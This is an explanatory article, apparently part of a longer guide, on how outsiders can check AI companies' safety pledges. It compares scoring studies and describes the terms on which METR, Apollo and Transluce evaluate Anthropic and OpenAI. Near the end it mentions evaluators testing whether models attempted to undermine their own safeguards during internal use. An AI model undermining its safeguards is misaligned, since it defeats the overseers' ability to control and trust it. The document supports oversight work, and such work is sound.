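| Share evaluation results (draft framework) | 9 July 2025, if due at release | Published a model card on 20 August | Late by six weeks, if the draft covered Grok 4 |
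| Report the model's capabilities and limitations (Seoul pledges) | No date | Published the same card | Kept |
| Assess the model's risks before deploying it (Seoul pledges) | 9 July 2025 | An adviser said xAI had run tests, but xAI published no results at the time | Impossible to tell |

Stelling and colleagues use the missing card as their example of a company not following through on its framework. The criticism is fair, but xAI could have argued that the draft didn't cover Grok 4. The February draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", and outsiders don't know when work on Grok 4 began.

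The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the August version. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. Someone who checked Grok 4 against the August version would find no such thresholds and might conclude that xAI had never proposed any.

Larger developers have had similar trouble. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It had called the March release experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and said that it was not a frontier model. Both companies were arguing that the condition for publishing had not been met, so a checker has to settle what "release" or "frontier" means before judging whether either company kept its promise.

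Six signatories of the Seoul pledges had published no framework when Stelling and colleagues did their study: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These are the clearest failures, because the signatories had pledged to publish a specific document by a specific date.

### Two attempts to score the whole industry

Checking one company takes an afternoon. Two groups of researchers have tried to score many companies, and their results look very different because they measured different things.

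| | White House study | Framework study |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether public documents show that a company kept its 2023 pledges | How complete and specific a company's written framework is |
| Companies | 16 | 12 |
| Questions | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100% |
| Evidence | The companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 | The framework alone |
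| Graders | Two people scored everything separately, then the whole team settled disagreements | One person scored first, and two others reviewed |
| Middle score | Mean of 53.3% | Median of 18% |
| Range | 13.3% (Apple) to 83.3% (OpenAI) | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |

In their study of the White House pledges, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues took their indicators from the pledges' wording. A company scored 1 on an indicator if they found enough evidence in its own publications that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they didn't. Only one of the eight pledges was about public reporting, so a company could keep any of the other seven without publishing evidence of it and still score 0.

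This matters most for the security of model weights, the weakest area, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure fits their other numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and the other two companies that scored above zero can have met only one each, which makes 8 points out of 48. A company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail, though some companies evidently disclosed some information. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%. Secrecy is a poor excuse there because a bounty works only if people know about it.

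The highest average score, 92.2% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is inflated for a different reason. Half of the companies made no audio or image models and got full marks anyway. The second step of the method would leave those companies out. The other eight averaged 83.9%, which is still the best result for any pledge.

The two graders initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. That is decent but not overwhelming, since two people answering yes-or-no questions by coin flip would agree about half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague pledges. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, but a stricter grader could have withheld it because encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

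Each indicator counts equally, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, counts for more than weight security, which has three. A company that writes excellent model cards but leaves its weights unprotected would score much higher than one that protects its weights but writes poor model cards. The cut-off date also put Apple at a disadvantage, because it signed in July 2024 and had only five months to publish anything, while the other companies had at least fifteen.

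Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve companies' safety frameworks, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". They calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting provisions that already exist.

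The weights also affect this ranking. The study gives equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33% because of its high governance score. Without governance, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. If treating risks counted double, Google DeepMind would move from just behind Meta to just ahead of it. AI Lab Watch, which also judges what companies do beyond their frameworks, scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%.

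Graders can also have conflicts of interest. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check G42's.

Neither study measures safety. The top-ranked version of Anthropic's policy took effect in May 2025. That same month, the company's filters that block help with bioweapons stopped covering contractors' chats, a lapse that The Next Web reported over a year later. A serious failure can therefore last for months under a well-written policy, and a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice.

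The scores are also getting old. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before the company dropped its promise to pause, and did not grade the compliance framework the company has named for SB 53. The White House study covers only the period before 2025. In both studies, the quotations and reasons behind each score are now more useful than the totals because they give a checker a place to start.

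### Why the answer is often "impossible to tell"

Most safety promises cover a company's internal operations, such as who can copy a model's weights or whether a monitor was running. Before Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its filters, nobody outside the company could have told whether a promise about them had been broken.

Testing the finished model helps only a little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and an outsider can't learn about those procedures by asking the model questions.

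Vague claims also make the comparison difficult. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make the kind of structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, so it is premature to talk about "auditing" them. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The argument is convincing for a claim like "the risk is low", but less so for narrow claims about safeguards. For example, someone with access to the logs could probably determine whether a filter ran on every chat.

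### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Their work would include checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. Anthropic described its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

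| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people see roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Each assessor gets selected models, records and staff for an agreed project |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto it | Assessors publish their own findings, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
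| Redaction | Only in categories set in advance, though Anthropic decides what fits them | OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information |
| Delay | None reported | OpenAI can ask for one |
| Ending it | No law requires Anthropic to keep METR's team | Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, and OpenAI need not renew them |

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) gives the fullest account of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic has three levels of access. At the lowest, it chooses what evaluators see and must approve what they publish. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Only METR has the highest level, which comes with about the same publication rights but much deeper access. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. That team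 is walled off from the rest of METR, which also works with Anthropic's competitors.

The difference from earlier reviews is considerable. In July, SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, published a pilot review of Anthropic's February risk report. It received the unredacted report and 110 more pages, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions in two months. But SecureBio saw only what Anthropic sent it, and Anthropic could have blocked the review.

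METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. That comment may be a reader's only clue that something important is missing. The narrower redaction rules haven't been tested on a difficult case yet, because METR did its heavily redacted November assessment under a broader rule that let Anthropic remove anything non-public.

OpenAI's terms are tighter and also vary more. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo has a team of six, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and will publish two reports.

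Apollo's rule on interviews is the most troublesome for anyone checking compliance. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If an engineer told Apollo that the company had skipped a required test, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other proof, such as a document, before publishing the claim. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could at least report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

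Even reaching that engineer could be difficult. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if Apollo's team is contacted by an employee not on a pre-approved list, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, added that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might find problems nobody had thought to mention. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

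Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The inability to publish results on internal-only models is a serious gap, since one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident was an unreleased prototype. The unredacted findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. A bad result could therefore lead to action without the public hearing of it.

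Amodei has kept his promise so far, though one autumn is too short to judge the "ongoing" part. Altman's is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised but plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, which asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI has not yet kept the promise, but calling it broken would be premature, because the company says it expects to deepen these relationships and intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027.

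### How much the evaluators can change

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before the terms came out, says that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also doubted METR's independence, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a significant amount of free computing on their models.

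The criticism that METR lacks authority is right. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. METR also can't order Anthropic to do anything. Its contract might let it sue if Anthropic blocked a report, which a reader of Amodei's pledge couldn't do, but that depends on terms the public hasn't seen.

For the fourth step of the method, though, information matters more than authority. METR's team could find out whether Anthropic's monitors were running on a given night and publish the answer. Readers would still have to trust METR's account of evidence they can't see, so a careful checker would write "kept, according to METR" and note any redactions beside it.

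OpenAI's assessors will settle fewer of these questions because they mostly study how models behave, not whether the company follows its framework. Apollo Research's project comes closest to settling them. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by developers, and the OpenAI pilot gives Apollo four to work on. One is that models have not attempted to undermine their own safeguards during internal use. A single well-documented attempt would disprove this claim, but if Apollo found none, the strength of that evidence would depend on the quality of the logs OpenAI let it see.
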